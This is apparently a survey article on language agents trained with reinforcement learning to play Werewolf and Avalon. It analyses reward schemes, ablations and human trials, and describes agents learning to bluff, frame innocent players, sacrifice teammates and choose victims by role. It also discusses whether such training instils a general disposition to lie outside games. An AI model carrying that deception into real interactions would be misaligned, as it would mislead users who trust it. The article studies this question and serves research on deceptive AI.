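# Betrayal and targeted elimination learned by reinforcement-trained agents in Werewolf and Avalon

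## Werewolf, Avalon and how language agents are trained to play them

Werewolf and Avalon are hidden-role games in which a small secret team plays against a larger team whose members do not know who their enemies are. Werewolf is a version of Mafia, a party game that Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986. Andrew Plotkin added the werewolf theme in 1997. Avalon, released in 2012, is the King Arthur variant of The Resistance, a card game by Don Eskridge. In both games, players spend most of their time talking. They accuse, defend and vote, and the secret team wins mostly by deceiving the others.

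Since 2023, several research groups have trained language agents on these games. A language agent is a program in which a large language model reads the state of play and writes the agent's statements and moves. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the games are attractive for training because the conversation is open-ended but the rules settle who won, so the result can serve as a training signal without anyone grading the conversation. They call the larger team the majority side and the secret team (the Werewolves in Werewolf, the evil players in Avalon) the hidden side. They also note the drawback that such games reward deception. An agent that gets better at playing a Werewolf may well be getting better at misleading players who trust it and at choosing whom to kill.

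### The rules of Werewolf

Versions of Werewolf differ in the number of players and the roles they include. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-only, seven-player version with two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. The Werewolves know each other's identities, while everyone else knows only their own role.

The game opens at night. One Werewolf proposes a victim, and the other sees the proposal and decides whom to kill. The Seer picks a player and learns whether that player is a Werewolf. The Doctor picks a player to protect, possibly themselves, without knowing whom the Werewolves have chosen. If the Doctor guesses right, nobody dies. Otherwise the victim leaves the game at once, with no chance to reveal their role or share their suspicions.

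In the morning everyone hears who died, if anyone did. The survivors then speak once each, in order. They may claim any role, even a false one, and may share or withhold what they learned at night. Each survivor then votes for another living player or abstains. The player with the most votes leaves the game, with ties broken at random. That player's role stays secret, but everyone can see who voted for whom. The majority side wins when both Werewolves are out, and the Werewolves win as soon as they equal the other survivors in number.

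That last condition makes games short. Two Werewolves start against five other players. If the Doctor protects the wrong player on the first two nights and the village votes out an innocent player on the first day, the game ends on the second night.

In a game log that Xu and colleagues print, a Werewolf wins after losing its partner. Players 0 and 4 were the Werewolves, and they killed a Villager on the first night. The Seer had happened to inspect player 0 and reported it, and the village voted player 0 out. Player 4, who had claimed to be a Villager, voted against another Villager that day and killed that Villager the following night. On the second day, player 4 treated player 0's guilt as settled, urged everyone to work together against the Werewolves, and joined the last Villager in voting out the Doctor. Player 4 killed the Seer that night, which left one Werewolf and one Villager.

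Other groups use different sets of roles. The version used by He and colleagues has six players and replaces the Doctor with a Witch, who has one potion to save the night's victim and another to poison a player.

### The rules of Avalon

No one is eliminated during a game of Avalon. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic game and turns it into a test environment for language models. A five-player game has three good players (Merlin and two Servants) and two evil ones (the Assassin and a Minion). The evil players know each other, and the Servants know only their own roles. Merlin knows who is evil but has to steer the Servants without drawing attention.

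The players attempt up to five missions. For each mission, the leader proposes a team of two or three, and everyone votes openly on it. If a strict majority approves, the team goes on the mission; otherwise, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team. On the mission, each team member secretly chooses to pass or fail it. The players learn how many fails there were but not who chose them, and one fail is usually enough for the mission to fail. Evil wins if three missions fail. Under the published rules, evil also wins if the players reject five proposals in a row for the same mission, whereas in Light and colleagues' version the fifth team goes on the mission without a vote.

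Sabotage in Avalon leaves stronger evidence than anything in Werewolf. When a two-player team's mission receives one fail vote, at least one of the two is certainly evil, so an evil player on a small team has a good reason to let the mission succeed and wait to sabotage a later one.

If three missions succeed, the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and evil wins if the guess is correct. Merlin can therefore lose by being too helpful. In an example from Light and colleagues, player 3 interprets the voting record so accurately that the Assassin correctly concludes the player must be Merlin, not a Servant. Servants sometimes pretend to know more than they do so that the Assassin will guess one of them instead.

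### Three acts that could count as betrayal

Betraying a player means acting against someone who relies on you, whether an opponent you have misled or your own teammate. Three acts in these games could fit that definition, and the rules treat them differently.

| Act | Werewolf | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading players who trust you | Permitted, never required | Permitted, never required |
| Teammate sacrifice | Forbidden in the night kill; permitted in the day's talk and vote | Permitted in talk and in votes on teams; forbidden in the final guess |
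| Choosing a victim by role | A kill every night is required; choosing by role is permitted | Required of the Assassin, who has to find Merlin |

Werewolf and Avalon allow players to make false claims, hide information and speak in ways that invite a wrong belief. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the similar game Among Us, counts all three as deception. Dized's *The Resistance*, an online edition of the Avalon rules, lets players say anything at any point but forbids them to show their character cards, since such proof would make tricking people impossible. No rule requires a Werewolf to lie, but a Werewolf who confessed would be unlikely to survive the next vote, so the pressure to lie comes from the winning condition.

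Two kinds of lie recur in the research: bluffing, which is falsely claiming a role or inventing information, and scapegoating, which is steering suspicion or votes onto a player known to be innocent. One of Xu and colleagues' Werewolves did both in a single speech. It was the last to speak on a day when nobody had claimed to be the Seer, so it claimed the role and said it had found that player 4, who was innocent, was a Werewolf.

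In Avalon a player can also break trust by playing a fail card. According to Dized's *support or sabotage*, good players on a mission must play success, while evil players may play either card. Evil players can therefore let every mission succeed and still win by finding Merlin. Players on the majority side also mislead others. In Werewolf, Seers conceal their role to stay alive, and in Avalon, a Servant posing as Merlin deceives the whole table to help the good side. A researcher who only counts false statements in a game will therefore include a fair amount of loyal behaviour.

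Teammate sacrifice means voting against or accusing a fellow member of the hidden side in order to look innocent. The rules of Werewolf bar the killers from choosing their partner at night, but not from voting against the partner by day. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the Seer had accused an agent's partner, and the agent reasoned that suspicion was already high and that voting against the partner would help its own disguise. It is debatable how far this wrongs the partner, who has no say in the sacrifice but may still win, because the side wins or loses together. In Avalon the sacrifice does less harm, because an exposed evil player keeps a seat and a vote.

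Targeted elimination is choosing whom to kill or vote out because of that player's inferred role or threat. The rules require Werewolves to kill every night, so an agent's choice of victim is evidence of learning, but the kill itself is not. For instance, the agent might kill a suspected Seer before a plain Villager. On the first night the Werewolves have no information about the other players' roles, and the best policy is to pick randomly among everyone except the two Werewolves, so that the Doctor cannot predict the target. Avalon leaves less room for choice. According to Dized's *ending the game and assassinating merlin*, the Assassin names one good player and wins only if that player is Merlin. Villagers also practise targeted elimination whenever they vote out someone they think is a Werewolf.

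### Prompted agents and trained agents

The simplest way to make a language model play is to prompt it, as Light and colleagues do with their Avalon agent. At each decision, the program gives the model the rules, its role and private knowledge, a running summary of the game, the current discussion and a request for an action. The model reasons in writing and answers, and a second call to a language model converts the answer into a move that the game software can read. The model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, never change, so it doesn't learn from one game to the next. Any treachery comes from the underlying model and the prompt.

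When Light and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to play on the evil side, it won 66.7% of its games, compared with 61.8% for a simple rule-based bot in the same role. On the good side, it won 22.2%, compared with the bot's 38.2%. The evil result is weak evidence of skill at lying because the opposing bots ignored everything that anyone said.

Training an agent can alter the weights of its language model, as in He and colleagues' work. It can also leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate network to choose among the moves the model proposes, as in Xu and colleagues' work. In that design, a learned habit of betrayal could be only in the small network, and removing that network restores the original model.

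Most of these systems rely on reinforcement learning, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents as a framework for making sequences of decisions under uncertainty, with delayed consequences and limited information. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. What changes is the policy: the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In symbols, a policy π gives action *a* the probability π(*a* | *s*) in situation *s*. The aim of training is the policy with the highest expected value of

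*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.95.

An outcome reward depends only on winning or losing. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave their agent 1 if its side reached its goal and 0 otherwise. The results were erratic. In Werewolf the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38, while in Avalon it rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reward signal, which gives the agent a single number at the end of a game for all the statements, inferences and votes that came before it.

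He and colleagues play each starting position eight times, compare each result with the other seven, and make everything the agent did in the better games more likely. If a Werewolf told a clever lie, cast a foolish vote and won anyway, training reinforces both the lie and the vote. Over enough games, the effect of useless moves should average out, and He and colleagues did get large gains from an outcome reward, though only after training the model by imitation.

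Designers often add shaping rewards, which agents receive for events during the game. Xu and colleagues give every winner +100 and every loser −100, and give the Werewolves another +5 for each successful night kill and +5 when the village votes out a player who is not a Werewolf. Shaping rewards speed up learning but make the results harder to interpret. An agent that learns to get innocent players voted out under this scheme is doing what the designers rewarded, whereas an agent rewarded only for the game's outcome either discovered the tactic itself or drew on what the language model already knew.

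Training methods also differ in who fills the other seats. Zhang and colleagues train one player among fixed language models. In self-play, copies of the learning agent play as its teammates and opponents, so they improve as it does. However, the strategies can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new one beating the last but losing to an older one. Population-based training addresses this by having the agent play with and against a varied pool of players. Xu and colleagues let the current policy play four of the seven seats and draw the other three players from a pool of its earlier versions and prompted agents with set styles, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser. A few systems instead use regret minimisation, which gradually shifts a strategy toward the moves that would have done better in hindsight.

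Supervised fine-tuning and preference training often come before reinforcement learning or replace it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists both among the standard ways of adapting a language model after its initial training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples. For instance, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on examples from 292 games that stronger models had won. This raised its win rate from 33% to 57% on the three games used for training, and reinforcement learning on the outcome then raised it to 81%. In preference training, people or programs mark one of two answers as better, and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred one. Usually, a second model first learns to predict these judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. Direct preference optimization skips the second model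 and trains on the comparisons themselves.

Any of these training methods can teach a model to deceive. A model trained to imitate winning Werewolves also learns to lie as they do, and one trained on comparisons learns whatever kind of lie the judges preferred.

### Role-play or disposition

Suppose that two models have gone through the same training and win equally often as Werewolves. The first lies only when it is assigned the Werewolf role. As the Seer it reports its inspections faithfully, and outside the game it is as honest as it was before training. Its lying is role-play, which the assigned character calls for and which stops when the assignment ends. The second model has become readier to lie in general, and will also mislead a customer who asks about a faulty product, even though no role calls for a lie. This is a disposition, a stable tendency to act a certain way across situations.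 We cannot distinguish the two models from game records if every lie in them comes from a player whose role rewards lying. Counting lies can also mislead, because training may change the kind of lie more than the number. In He and colleagues' games, reinforcement learning raised the share of hidden-side speeches that framed a known innocent from 22% to 34%, while the share containing a known falsehood fell from 13% to 8%. Finding out which model trained traitors resemble therefore requires tests outside the game, such as the assistant dialogues in which He and colleagues also checked their models for lying.

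## A policy that chooses among a language model's proposed moves (2023)

Xu and colleagues built their Werewolf agent to correct for the predictable choices of prompted language models. In one of their examples, only a Werewolf, the Seer and the Doctor remain, all three know one another's roles, and the Werewolf must get a kill past the Doctor that night to win. Its best policy is to pick a victim at random, because the Doctor then can't guess right more than half the time. When Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in this situation ten times, it chose the Doctor nine times and the Seer once. A Doctor who knew this pattern would protect itself and nearly always win.

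Xu and colleagues published their solution in 2023 and tested it further in a 2024 version. The language model writes the possible moves, and a small network is trained to choose among them. The agent bluffs and frames innocent players, and the researchers print one case in which it votes against its own partner. Because separate components write and choose the moves, we can ask how much of this treachery comes from training the network.

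### How the agent makes a move

Before each decision, the language model sorts the agent's information. It classes the agent's role and night actions, the announcements and the votes as facts. It labels everything other players say as a potential truth or a potential deception, depending on how reliable the speaker seems.

To judge reliability, the model outputs each player's most likely role, its reasoning, the supporting evidence and a confidence from 5 (a pure guess) to 10 (certainty). The reliability score equals the confidence, or 11 minus the confidence if the most likely role is Werewolf. Only players who score above 6 count as truthful. A suspected Werewolf can score at most 11 − 5 = 6, so the agent treats everything that player says as a potential deception. The agent's record leaves out statements that the model never cites as evidence.

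A Werewolf already knows which side everyone is on, but it must deduce which opponents are the Seer and the Doctor to decide whom to kill. Any targeted elimination by role therefore depends on guesses by the language model, which receives no training.

The model then proposes three moves. For kills and votes, the program prompts the model once for several actions that reflect different strategies. For speeches, the program prompts for one at a time, each strategically different from the ones before, because this produced better and more varied speeches. Each proposal comes with private reasoning that the other players never see.

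Xu and colleagues print one such set of speeches, for a Werewolf that believes player 1 is the Seer. In one proposal, the Werewolf claims to be the Seer and says it has found player 1 to be a Werewolf. In another, it casts suspicion on players 2 and 3 to spread confusion. In the last, it says little and lets the others begin to doubt each other.

The trained network makes the final choice. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, converts the situation and each of the three proposals. The network compares the situation with each proposal and gives each one a score, and the scores determine the probabilities:

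π(*a*ᵢ | *s*) = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *q* is the network's representation of the situation and *k*ᵢ is its representation of proposal *i*, each a list of *d* numbers. The product *q* · *k*ᵢ is large when the two match well. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training changes only how the network computes *q* and *k*. The network cannot edit or combine the proposals, or request a fourth.

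### How the network learns to choose

Training began with behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to imitate recorded choices. It continued with reinforcement learning using MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization. The algorithm estimates how well the agent will do from each situation, reinforces choices that turn out better than estimated, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

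Xu and colleagues drew the other three players from a pool that started with six prompted agents, three for each side. On the hidden side, the "quiet follower" lies low and goes along with other people's opinions, and the "active contributor" poses as a Villager busy looking for Werewolves. The "aggressive accuser" is prompted to accuse others to create chaos and divert suspicion from itself. On the majority side, one agent hides its role, one reveals it after learning something important, and one has no set style.

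Scapegoating was part of the training games from the start because a prompt included an instruction to do it. During reinforcement learning, the network did not copy the accuser, because the updates used only the learning agents' moves. But it learned in games where its partner might be framing people and where, as a Villager, it might have to see through such accusations.

### What the reward encourages

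Besides wins, night kills and the expulsion of innocent players, Xu and colleagues reward saves, inspections and individual votes.

| Event | Werewolves | Majority side |
|---|---|---|
| A side wins or loses the game | +100 or −100 | +100 or −100 |
| The Werewolves kill a player | +5 | −5 |
| The Doctor saves the victim | −5 | Doctor +5 |
| The Seer identifies a Werewolf | −2 | Seer +2 |
| The village votes out an innocent player | +5 | −5 |
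| The village votes out a Werewolf | −5 | −5 (as printed) |
| A player votes for an innocent player | +1 | That voter −1 |
| A player votes for a Werewolf | −1 | That voter +1 |
| A player abstains | 0 | 0 |

The −5 for a majority side that votes out a Werewolf is almost certainly a misprint for +5. As printed, it would penalise the majority for doing what it must do to win, and every other event in the table has opposite signs for the two sides. The trained agents' behaviour also fits +5 better. In one situation that Xu and colleagues examined, training made Villagers much less likely to abstain, whereas a penalty for every expulsion would encourage abstaining.

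These rewards differ greatly among the three kinds of betrayal. Scapegoating directly earns the Werewolves 5 points when the village expels an innocent player, plus 1 point for each vote any player casts against an innocent player.

A night kill earns the Werewolves 5 points whoever dies, so the table gives no extra points for killing the Seer. An agent could still learn to prefer killing the Seer or the Doctor, because killing the Seer prevents a possible loss of 2 points a night and killing the Doctor prevents a possible loss of 5. Either death also makes a Werewolf win more likely.

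Teammate sacrifice is the only one of these acts that the shaping rewards discourage. If training produced it anyway, the agent must have learned that sacrificing a teammate helps win the game enough to outweigh the penalty.

### The price of sacrificing a teammate

Suppose a Werewolf can cast the deciding vote to expel its partner, and nobody will be expelled otherwise. That vote loses the Werewolves 5 points. A win is worth 200 points more than a loss, so each percentage point of win probability is worth 2 points. The sacrifice is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points. If an innocent player would have been expelled instead, the Werewolves also miss out on the 5 points for that expulsion, so the total loss is 10 points and the chance of winning must rise by more than 5 percentage points.

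A discount factor of 0.95 per step raises these thresholds slightly. If the game ends on the third night, a Werewolf voting on the first day has four more decisions to make: a kill, a speech, a vote and another kill. The 200 points are then worth about 163 at the time of the first vote, and the thresholds rise to roughly 3 and 6 percentage points.

These are low thresholds, and the penalty alone would not deter an agent that expected a real advantage. Losing the partner is a much greater deterrent. If the Werewolves make a successful kill on the first night, two Werewolves face four opponents. If the village then expels an innocent player, one more kill leaves two against two, and the Werewolves win. If it expels a Werewolf instead, the survivor faces four opponents alone and needs at least another kill, then the expulsion of an innocent player, and then one more kill to win. Casting the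 deciding vote against a partner can help only if it earns enough trust to make up for this loss.

If a Werewolf's partner will be eliminated anyway, the team loses a member and takes the 5-point penalty however the other Werewolf votes. Voting against the partner gives the survivor a voting record that looks innocent, and it lowers the reward by at most one more point, which a rise of half a percentage point in win probability would offset. Even that one-point loss is uncertain, because the rules give a voter +1 for voting for a Werewolf, and Xu and colleagues do not explain how this reward and the one-point penalty apply when the voter is also a Werewolf.

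An agent that maximises this reward should therefore readily vote against a partner who would be eliminated anyway, but seldom cast the deciding vote against a partner. Players vote simultaneously, so the agent has to judge from the discussion whether its vote will be decisive.

### Sacrifice, bluffing and killing in the printed games

In Xu and colleagues' example of sacrifice, the Seer had accused the agent's partner and the agent judged suspicion to be "quite high" already, so the partner would probably have been eliminated anyway. We cannot be sure, because Xu and colleagues do not give the final vote count.

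Their two complete game logs contain no such vote. In the game the Werewolves won, player 4 voted against a Villager while the village expelled player 4's exposed partner. In the game the Werewolves lost, the Werewolves, players 2 and 3, both cast doubt on the Seer during the first day's discussion and voted against the Seer. Three players voted against player 2, who left the game.

Player 3 had reason to stay loyal, because one more vote against the Seer would have produced a tie, which the rules break at random. But the two Werewolves had followed a pattern that Xu and colleagues warn about elsewhere, in which Werewolves defend each other and vote together until the village notices. The Seer inspected player 3 that night and announced the result in the morning. Player 3 called the Seer a liar and a likely Werewolf, but the other five survivors all voted player 3 out.

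The Werewolves also approached killing the Seer differently in these two games. In the game they lost, player 3 tried to kill the Seer on the second night, but the Doctor anticipated this and saved the Seer. In the game they won, the Seer had also revealed its role on the first day, but player 4 killed a plain Villager that night and left the Seer until the next. Either choice can make sense, because an exposed Seer is the most dangerous opponent but also the player the Doctor is most likely to protect. Two games are too few to show whether the network had learned to mix the two approaches.

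The bluffing example, in which the last speaker of the day poses as the Seer, shows more planning. The Werewolf's private reasoning lists two purposes, deflecting suspicion from itself and guiding the vote. In its speech, the Werewolf also asks the Doctor to protect it that night, which would waste the Doctor's protection. Xu and colleagues call the timing perfect, since nobody can speak afterwards to dispute the claim. That advantage lasts only until the next morning, when the real Seer, if alive, can say that the speaker lied.

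The agents sometimes deceive by holding back. In another example, a Werewolf chooses not to vote against an opponent, reasoning that an open accusation could make it a target when everyone else is calling for unity.

The agents are not always good liars. Some Werewolves reveal their role by accident, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model having to reason as a Werewolf and then speak as somebody else in the same answer. Others contradict themselves. A Werewolf that claims to be the Doctor on the first day may say on the second that it has no information from the night. Even in the game that the Werewolves won, player 0 opened the discussion by suggesting that the village concentrate on finding the Seer and the Doctor, which would be a strange priority for anyone but a Werewolf. Training improves the deception by screening out lies that would fail. Xu and colleagues report that generating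 several proposals and letting the trained network choose among them made accidental confessions much rarer and reduced the contradictions.

### The first-night kill

Xu and colleagues compared the trained agent's choice of victim on the first night with that of a prompted agent that deduces roles in the same way but proposes only one move. The best policy on that night is to choose evenly among the five opponents. The trained agent's choices were almost uniform, but the prompted agent had a clear bias toward killing player 0, which a Doctor could exploit by always saving that player.

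We can work out how often the Doctor succeeds against an even choice. A Doctor that protects itself is one of five equally likely victims, so it makes a save with probability 1/5. A Doctor that protects someone else does not know who the Werewolves are. Of the six other players, four are possible victims and two are Werewolves, so the chance falls to

(4/6) × (1/5) = 2/15, or about 0.13.

Self-protection is therefore better, and training taught the Doctor to rely on it. The prompted Doctor protected itself with probability 0.62, and the trained Doctor did so with probability 0.94. If each possible victim is equally likely to be attacked, this raises the chance of a save from about 0.175 to 0.196. That is only about two more saves on that night in every hundred games, a small benefit for such a large change in behaviour.

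Choosing victims evenly is good play, but it isn't targeted elimination, because the agent is ignoring roles it cannot know. It may not show much strategic learning either. Training includes a small entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over the available options. When all victims are equally good, this bonus alone pushes the policy toward an even choice. The bonus did not outweigh the game's own rewards, though, since the Doctor's choice became less even.

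The language model must also have contributed to this result. Its three proposals cannot cover all five possible victims, so the network's choice of victim could be nearly uniform only if the proposals varied from game to game.

In the remaining comparison, a Villager has heard two players claim to be the Seer. The prompted agent abstained with probability 0.69, although at least one of the two had to be lying. The trained agent abstained much less often and learned to vote out the Werewolf posing as the Seer, so the training that helps Werewolves also teaches Villagers to detect a bluff.

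### How much the network adds

Xu and colleagues removed the agent's parts one after another and had the reduced agent play against the full one to measure how much each part contributed. The figures in parentheses are the uncertainties they report.

| Agent | Win rate as Werewolves | Win rate on the majority side |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.70 (0.03) | 0.30 (0.03) |
| The language model chooses among its own proposals | 0.61 (0.04) | 0.23 (0.03) |
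| The language model makes a single proposal | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.22 (0.04) |
| The language model also skips the role deduction | 0.54 (0.04) | 0.16 (0.02) |

Even the simplest agent wins more than half its games as the Werewolves against opponents with the full system, partly because this version of the game favours the Werewolves. When the full agent plays both sides, the Werewolves win 70% of the time.

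Extra proposals barely help when the language model chooses among them, because it keeps making choices based on the same preferences. The trained network adds 9 percentage points for the Werewolves and 7 for the majority side, so its training helped honest roles nearly as much as treacherous ones.

To learn about deception in particular, we want to know how much of the Werewolves' gain, from winning 0.61 of their games to winning 0.70, comes from choosing better speeches. With training applied only to kills and votes, they won 0.66. This suggests that speeches account for a little less than half of the gain, but both steps are about as large as the uncertainties, so the split could easily be quite different.

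Speech matters in the game as a whole. In the 2023 version of the study, Xu and colleagues silenced several agents and had them play against the full agent. The full agent's win rate fell from 0.30 to 0.06 when it could not speak. Xu and colleagues do not say which side these results are for, but the win rates with speech match those for the majority side. Villagers who cannot talk have almost no way to pool what they know, so a Werewolf's lies are useful mainly because they disrupt a discussion that would otherwise help the village.

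Xu and colleagues also ran a tournament between their agent and four others, with 100 games for each pairing and assignment of sides. Their agent did best on both sides against every opponent. One of the four also had a trained policy, but it chose from 13 fixed actions, such as targeting player 0 or claiming to be the Seer, before the language model wrote the speech. People had included bluffing in that list by hand, whereas in the main system the language model has to propose the bluff itself.

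Training against a varied pool of players seems to have helped a little. An agent trained by pure self-play won 0.66 (0.02) of its games as the Werewolves and 0.26 (0.04) on the majority side, both 4 percentage points below the full agent.

Xu and colleagues also attached the trained network to language models that had not been used in its training, and it improved their play without further training. They then tested the network, which had been trained on seven-player games, in games of other sizes. It raised the agent's win rate from 0.18 to 0.23 with six players and from 0.27 to 0.30 with eight. They expect the network to work when a player is added or removed, but not after a major change such as a new winning condition.

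The network's transfer to other language models suggests that it learned general preferences about which kinds of move suit which situations. If it had only corrected one model's quirks, such as a tendency to kill player 0, it would be of little use to a model with different quirks. The result does not show whether the learned preferences favour treachery.

### Games with people

For the 2024 version, Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people and randomly assigned them to two kinds of game. In one, one person or AI agent played with six copies of the trained agent. In the other, one person or AI agent played with six people. Each participant played ten games in a row and knew which players were AI agents, but not their roles.

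| Player | With six trained agents: as a Werewolf | With six trained agents: on the majority side | With six people: as a Werewolf | With six people: on the majority side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.03) | 0.54 (0.08) | 0.29 (0.06) |
| Trained agent | 0.70 (0.03) | 0.30 (0.03) | 0.67 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.05) |
| Person | 0.67 (0.08) | 0.28 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.08) | 0.38 (0.07) |

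The games with six people are the better test of deception, because the agent has to mislead people who can talk to one another. As a Werewolf, the trained agent won these games as often as a person did, although it had never trained with people. The prompted agent's win rate was 13 percentage points lower. That gap is only slightly larger than the combined uncertainty of the two figures, so it is suggestive evidence that training made the agent better at beating people. A win doesn't measure the agent's lying alone, because its Werewolf partner in these games was a person also trying to fool the village.

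In the earlier version of the study, eighty people each played ten games with six AI agents. Xu and colleagues report the win rate for each successive game, which shows how results change as people get used to an agent. The results below are for people on the majority side, averaged separately over the first five and last five games.

| Werewolf agent | Games 1 to 5 | Games 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
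| Simplest prompted agent | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Agent with role deduction and several proposals, but no trained network | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Full agent | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that people learn to exploit the weaker agents, while their results against the full agent stay fairly even. The full agent was harder to beat throughout, but people improved against it too, by 10 percentage points, compared with 12 against the agent that lacked only the trained network. Eighty people were spread over eight conditions, so each figure for a single game probably rests on about ten players, too few for a difference of 2 points to mean anything. The trained network made the Werewolves stronger, but these results do not show that it made them harder for people to learn to exploit.

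The participants agreed to a consent form explaining that Werewolf involves deceptive communication and that the AI agents might make dishonest statements.

### Whether training taught the agent to betray

The language model generated every bluff, false accusation and vote against a partner that the agent could choose. Its prompts described it as an expert player, specified its role, and included an instruction to reason "only to yourself" before addressing the others. The voting prompt for Werewolves also included an instruction to maximise the Werewolves' benefit. With these instructions, a model can propose voting against a doomed partner without any training on the game. The sample proposals confirm this for bluffing, since they included a false claim to be the Seer before the network chose among them.

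Training could still make betrayal more common. If at least one of the three proposals were a bluff in 60% of situations, and all three were bluffs in 10%, the network could bluff at any rate between 10% and 60%, depending on how it chose. A network that learned to pick a bluff whenever one was available would bluff in 60% of situations, even though the language model had come up with every bluff.

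To find out whether this happened, we would need to know how often the language model proposes each tactic, how often it picks that tactic when it chooses for itself, and how often the trained network picks it. Xu and colleagues compare action distributions with and without training in only three situations: the Werewolves' first kill, the Doctor's first save and the Villager's vote between two supposed Seers. Only the first is a decision by the hidden side, and none is a speech. They give an example of sacrifice but not its frequency, so we can't tell whether training changed how often it occurs.

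Xu and colleagues call concealment, cooperation, bluffing and sacrifice "emergent" behaviours, which could suggest that they arose through training. The 2023 version is more carefully worded: it discusses the three measured situations under the heading of behaviours induced by reinforcement learning and lists bluffing and sacrifice separately, among "other" emergent behaviours.

The evidence for a real effect of training is less direct. The network improved the Werewolves' results, made accidental confessions rarer and remained useful with other language models, so it must have learned something about which moves help a Werewolf. Because lies are often the best moves in this game, the network probably learned something about when to lie. An agent that lies at better moments could win more often without lying more often.

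Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* that this method relies on a fixed language model for its proposals, so training cannot teach the network to choose a strategy that the model never suggests.

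## Writing the learned strategy into the model's weights (2025)

In 2025, Xu and colleagues published Latent Space Policy Optimization, a method that trains the language model itself so that the agent would not depend on a fixed model's suggestions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in the same seven-player version of Werewolf.

Methods for solving games need a limited list of moves, but a Werewolf player can say anything. Xu and colleagues therefore sort the model's statements into a few types, compute how often each role should use each type, and train the model to speak accordingly. They then collect new statements from the trained model and repeat the process, for three iterations in all.

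### Sorting statements into strategies

In each iteration the model plays 1,000 games, filling every seat. Whenever a player must speak, the model writes three strategically different statements, and the program picks one at random for the player to say. An embedding model converts each statement into a list of 1,536 numbers, and k-means clustering then divides each role's statements into *k* groups with similar meanings. Each group counts as one strategy, such as posing as a Villager. Kills, inspections, saves and votes don't need to be grouped, because players already choose them from a short list.

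The researchers set the number of groups, starting with three for Werewolves and two for every other role, and adding one in each later iteration. The Werewolves' list of strategies therefore grows from three to five regardless of what the model learns, so only the contents of the groups can be evidence of learning.

Sorting also discards information, because a clumsy accusation and a persuasive one in the same group count as the same move. Brown, Lerer and colleagues warn in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) that simplifying a game in this way can miss important strategic nuances, and that choosing a good simplification requires already knowing how to play the game well. Sorting the statements again in each iteration partly solves this problem.

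### Solving the simplified game

Xu and colleagues solve the simplified game by counterfactual regret minimisation, in which an agent repeatedly plays against itself and keeps a running total of regret for each move. The regret for a move is the amount by which the player would have done better by making that move than by following its current strategy:

*R*ₜ(*a*) = *R*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *u*(*a*, σₜ) − *u*(σₜ)

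Here σₜ is everyone's strategy in round *t* of the calculation, *u*(σₜ) is the player's expected payoff under it, and *u*(*a*, σₜ) is the payoff if the player makes move *a* instead and everything else stays the same. In the next round, the player chooses each move with probability proportional to its total regret, with negative totals counted as zero.

Suppose a Werewolf can either claim to be the Seer or keep quiet, and starts by doing each half the time. The payoffs in this invented example are percentage chances of winning.

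| Round | Probability of claiming | Payoff of claiming | Payoff of keeping quiet | Payoff of current strategy | Total regret, claiming | Total regret, keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 50 | 60 | +10 | −10 |
| 2 | 100% | 40 | 60 | 40 | +10 | +10 |
| 3 | 50% | | | | | |

In round 1, claiming does 10 points better than the mixed strategy, so in round 2 the Werewolf always claims. By then the village has learned to distrust such claims, and keeping quiet would have done 20 points better. Summed over both rounds, claiming and keeping quiet now have the same advantage over the strategies the Werewolf played, so it returns to an even mixture. A village that adapts pushes the Werewolf toward lying unpredictably. Because the strategy swings from round to round, the method takes the average over all rounds as its final strategy.

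The full game has far too many situations for a table like this one, so Xu and colleagues train a neural network for each role to estimate the regrets, and they look only a few moves ahead before playing out the rest of the game with the current strategies. They describe the resulting policies as near-optimal, but the proof by Brown and colleagues covers only two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Werewolf has seven players, who may not know their teammates, so the case for these policies rests on how well they play.

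### What the payoffs encourage

Xu and colleagues changed the rewards used for the 2023 agent. Every winner gets +300 and every loser gets −300. Survivors get +5 each round. A player whom the village votes out gets −10. The other players get +5 if that player was an opponent and −5 if that player was a teammate. Players on the majority side also get +20 for a correct vote and −20 for an incorrect one.

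This scheme gives Werewolves 5 points for each innocent player the village expels, so it still rewards successful scapegoating directly. It gives no points for a night kill, so an agent that learns to kill the Seer before a Villager must have learned that this helps it survive or win.

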